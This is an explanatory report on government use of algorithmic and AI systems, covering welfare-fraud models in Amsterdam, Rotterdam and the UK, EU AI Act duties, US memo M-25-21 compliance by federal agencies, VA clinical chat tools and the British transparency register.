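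De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the task was unsuitable from the start. De Zwart questions whether a city should use data about past behaviour to judge what its residents will do, and suggests building a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amnesty International (2023) considers it virtually impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. That is probably true, but it applies to caseworkers too. The council's argument about proportionality is stronger because it doesn't depend on the model being biased. If only 3% of applicants commit fraud, even a fair model will put many honest people under suspicion, and the city has to show that the benefits justify this.

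Others involved in the debate see a double standard. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found biased. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. This objection is a reason to keep testing caseworkers, but it doesn't justify using Smart Check, which had not proved better than they were. Reviewing a small random sample of applications, including some that nobody suspected, would show whom caseworkers wrongly flag and whom they miss. It would also give the city fairer training data if it ever built another model.

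### Rotterdam and the UK

Rotterdam took much less care than Amsterdam. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

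Reporters who reconstructed Rotterdam's model found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Non-Dutch mothers with money problems were among those it rated the highest risk, and being young or speaking little Dutch raised their scores further, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review, according to the Pulitzer Center.

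According to the government's answers to parliament, Rotterdam had defended the model by saying that it only estimated the risk of fraud and didn't detect it (Tweede Kamer, 2021). This is accurate, but a high score still led to an investigation.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions tested its model for fairness but published less detail than Amsterdam. The department uses machine learning to pick out suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In a fairness analysis from February 2024, released after a freedom of information request, it found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had not analysed race, sex or religion.

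The department removed details of which groups fared worse, arguing that fraudsters could exploit this information. It also judged that continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate, partly because a person makes the final decision. It's hard to see how fraudsters would benefit from knowing whether the model wrongly flags more disabled people, though they might learn something from a list of inputs. Without the results for each group, outsiders can't judge whether the department was right to keep using the model.

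### What the EU AI Act will require of public bodies

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists as high-risk AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A model like Smart Check would very probably qualify. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July delayed them until 2 December 2027.

A public body that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions and give trained, competent staff the authority to oversee it. It must ensure any data it supplies is relevant and representative, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk to people's rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also register its use in an EU database and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

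The organisation must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm it could cause them and how staff will oversee it. It must also set out what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation reports the results to the national supervisory authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

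Amsterdam had already done much of this voluntarily. Because it built Smart Check itself, the city would also have had a developer's duties, such as managing risks and examining the training data for bias. These rules would help most in a city like Rotterdam, which used its model for years without testing whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

The Act encourages organisations to involve affected people in the rights assessment but doesn't require it, and it gives those people no veto. It also doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or specify which error rate should be equal. A city that completes the assessment in 2027 will still have to choose between the measures in Amsterdam's table and defend its choice to the people it wrongly investigates.

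## US federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI

European public bodies have until December 2027 to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet similar duties, and several missed the deadline. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, set the US duties in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

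The memo replaced one from the Biden administration but kept many of its safeguards. Charles Worthington of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) summarised the new policy as "keep doing what we're doing, but go faster" in an email published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group.

### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact under the memo when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud, hiring federal staff and identifying criminal suspects. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

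Suppose a model flags disability claims as possible fraud. If a flag alone stops someone's payments, it is plainly a principal basis for the decision. If an investigator reads the file and phones the claimant first, the agency could argue that the investigator's findings are the basis, even though nobody would have investigated without the flag. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but the memo doesn't explain how to settle a case like this.

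The memo doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a federal version of Australia's income averaging would be exempt. It also gives the public no new legal rights.

### The seven minimum practices

An agency must do seven things for each high-impact use:

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce the risks |
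| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, costs and possible harms |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, falling performance and changes in the system or its use, where feasible |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who act on the output |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeal | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
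| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and consider what they say |

The impact assessment must include comments from a reviewer who works for the agency but did not help develop the system. An official must then sign to accept the risk.

The testing rule explicitly covers models bought from suppliers. An agency that can't see the model, code or data must either query the system and observe its outputs, or send test data to the supplier and get the results. The first method gives better evidence, because the supplier doesn't run the test or see the test inputs in advance.

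The memo sets no minimum accuracy. Agencies must stop using a high-impact system if they can't properly reduce its risks, but they decide for themselves what level of performance is good enough.

### Alternatives to compliance

An agency that had not put the practices in place by the deadline had to "safely discontinue" the AI. It could also avoid some or all of the practices in other ways:

| Route | Conditions |
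|---|---|
| Reclassify the use as not high-impact | Written explanation if OMB presumes the use is high-impact, with a public summary |
| Run it as a pilot | Limited scale and duration, approval from the chief AI officer, and the practices applied where practicable |
| Waive one or more practices | Written risk assessment, report to OMB within 30 days, yearly renewal and a public summary |

Reclassification is usually the easiest route because it removes all seven duties at once and doesn't need yearly renewal. A waiver requires the chief AI officer to show that complying with a duty would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work.

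Agencies rarely use waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found about 20 agencies' compliance plans in 2025, and no agency confirmed in its plan that it had approved a waiver. By April 2026 the Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it didn't need a waiver because it had classified the tool as not high-impact.

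### What agencies had done by April

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline and compared some of their answers with their inventories, the lists of AI uses that most agencies must publish each year. It published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

VA had the most to do, filling in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It took four others out of deployment by retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage. According to MeriTalk, VA's original 2025 inventory listed 367 uses, of which 138 were deployed, so high-impact systems made up roughly two-thirds of those in use.

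Other agencies had gaps even with only a few high-impact uses. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department retired one system and gave no information about appeals for its other two.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified a records management system as not high-impact. The agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists files dated 7 April and 4 May, so the agency was still revising it a month after the deadline.

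The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had posted no update. A copy of the Justice Department's inventory page from April still had a file that was last updated in January 2025 and used the old memo's risk categories (DOJ, 2025).

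### What has changed since April

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection, part of DHS, downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason. The agency also erased the tool's safeguard entries, so outsiders could no longer see the work it had reported.

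Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also part of DHS, moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE retired Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely immigrants were to evade the authorities. Outsiders can't tell whether ICE retired it because it had failed a test or because ICE no longer wanted it.

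Some of the changes made the inventory more informative. DHS reclassified one airport security tool as high-impact and added details of its safeguards. It also disclosed that ICE had used a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The previous inventory had listed that tool as not yet deployed.

As of April, the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI uses. In September an inspector general told the agency to improve how it classifies such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

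### What an inventory entry reveals

Ambient AI Scribe listens to VA consultations and drafts the notes. VA has classified it as high-impact, even though the department was still piloting it and could have claimed an exemption from the minimum practices. *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reports that VA wants a department-wide contract for the technology.

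An outsider can work out from this classification and M-25-21 which documents VA should hold once the scribe is in full use: test results, an impact assessment, an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepted the risk. But the memo doesn't require VA to publish any of them or to name the reviewer, who works for VA. A completed testing field therefore shows that VA claims to have tested the scribe, but it doesn't have to show how many consultations VA used or how many notes contained the wrong drug.

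Publishing a result helps only if readers know what it measures. *Artificial Intelligence (AI); the VA and the Veteran* (2026), an opinion article in the Clermont Sun, reports that VA claims 98.12% accuracy for another system, which fills in memoranda about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. If that figure refers to whole memoranda, about one in 50 contains an error. If it refers to individual fields, and each memorandum has 20 fields with independent errors, about 68% of memoranda are entirely correct.

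Veterans would also want to know how many cases VA tested and whether the errors tend to leave out exposures that could support a claim.

### Chat tools in VA clinics

VA's compliance fields covered only the systems it had classified as high-impact, but its inspector general found that staff were doing similar clinical work with tools outside that category. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general-purpose chat tools that VA lets staff use with patient information.

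VA did not know how widely clinicians used the tools. The inspectors looked at an application where staff shared prompts, the instructions they type into a chat tool. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 helped write clinical notes, 17 summarised patients' care and six had other purposes. Most of this work resembles what the scribe does, but VA had not required the same testing or monitoring.

VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and emphasised that users were responsible for the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that a clinician can copy into a patient's record. The inspectors are right, and the difference matters because a later reader may not know that AI wrote part of the record.

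The inspectors also searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI errors and VA had no way to identify notes that staff had written with AI.

The review did not measure how often VA's chat tools make mistakes. The inspectors instead cited outside research that found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of those hallucinations capable of affecting diagnosis or treatment. If the 1.5% refers to sentences and errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one hallucination that could affect diagnosis or treatment. VA's rate could be higher or lower, because clinicians write their own prompts, which VA doesn't check.

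The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interviews and documents for the review. They judged that this use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. They still used prompts that others had evaluated and checked the output against the original material. VA could ask its clinicians to take the same precautions without applying every federal requirement to every chat.

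VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preliminary warning issued in January, had already led VA to involve its patient safety centre. VA has since agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to chat tools and to track AI errors. It agreed only in principle to define which clinical uses of chat tools are allowed. The target date for all of this is April 2027, a year after the federal deadline.

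VA may struggle to do the work well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has listed VA's health care as high-risk since 2015 and its purchasing since 2019, partly because of trouble with modernisation projects and managing purchasing staff. GAO repeated both warnings in testimony on AI in September 2025. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (2025), GAO's summary of that testimony, notes that VA's AI uses increased between 2023 and 2024. A department that has trouble buying ordinary software will probably find it even harder to negotiate access to a supplier's model and test results.

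### The incentive to classify downwards

An agency that labels a system high-impact takes on seven duties and may have to switch the system off if it fails to meet them. The agency's own officials decide on the label, and even careful officials will be tempted to withhold it in doubtful cases because that means less work.

High-impact systems made up 12% of the 2025 federal inventory, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies listed another 110 uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but that they decided were not, often explaining that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask instead whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test is easier to apply but would bring in many more systems, including some with little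 influence on the outcome.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, thinks agencies have been too cautious. In August 2026, it advised them that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review provides the justification for the decision.

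This reasoning is sound for applicants whose files the official reviews. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, AI ranks them, and an official carefully reads the top 50 applications. The official's review may justify the ten appointments, but nobody has reviewed the other 950 applicants, so the ranking is the only basis for rejecting them. An agency that considers only the appointments could wrongly classify the tool as not high-impact.

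The classification also depends on the agency keeping enough reviewers. In October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a person in the AI loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an agency classifies a tool as low-impact because staff check its work, then loses those staff, it needs to classify the tool again.

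There is still a good case for keeping the high-impact category narrow, because specialists who spend weeks assessing an assistant that drafts meeting notes have less time to assess a model that identifies criminal suspects. The Department of Energy may have been right to downgrade Copilot if its staff used it for ordinary office work.

VA's experience suggests that agencies should classify each use of a product rather than the product as a whole, which is also how M-25-21 is worded. Copilot could be low-impact for scheduling meetings and high-impact for writing clinical notes. This is difficult to check in the inventories because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report many ordinary commercial products together. A general entry for office software could therefore include a clinical use without identifying it.

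Outside review of the downgrades would make agencies less tempted to downgrade systems, without enlarging the high-impact category. OMB can already ask agencies for their written explanations, and a small team could read all 110 cases in full.

### The British register

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) gives public bodies a template for describing their algorithmic tools in a central register. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. "Significantly influence" is a broader test than "principal basis", so a fraud model that only selects people for investigation should fall within it more easily. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would be mandatory for central departments.

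UK departments were slow to publish their records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025, though the register has grown since. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 entries in the US inventory, but that total includes internal tools, planned systems and retired ones, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, mainly because the agency began to report research projects.

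The British template is better suited to showing evidence of testing. It has fields for measures of a model's performance, a description of the data, and an account of how staff use the output and how people can appeal. A full record could contain the error rates that a completed US compliance field may leave out. But the standard sets no minimum performance, and departments write their own records. Outsiders got the redacted fairness analysis of Britain's benefits model through a freedom of information request.
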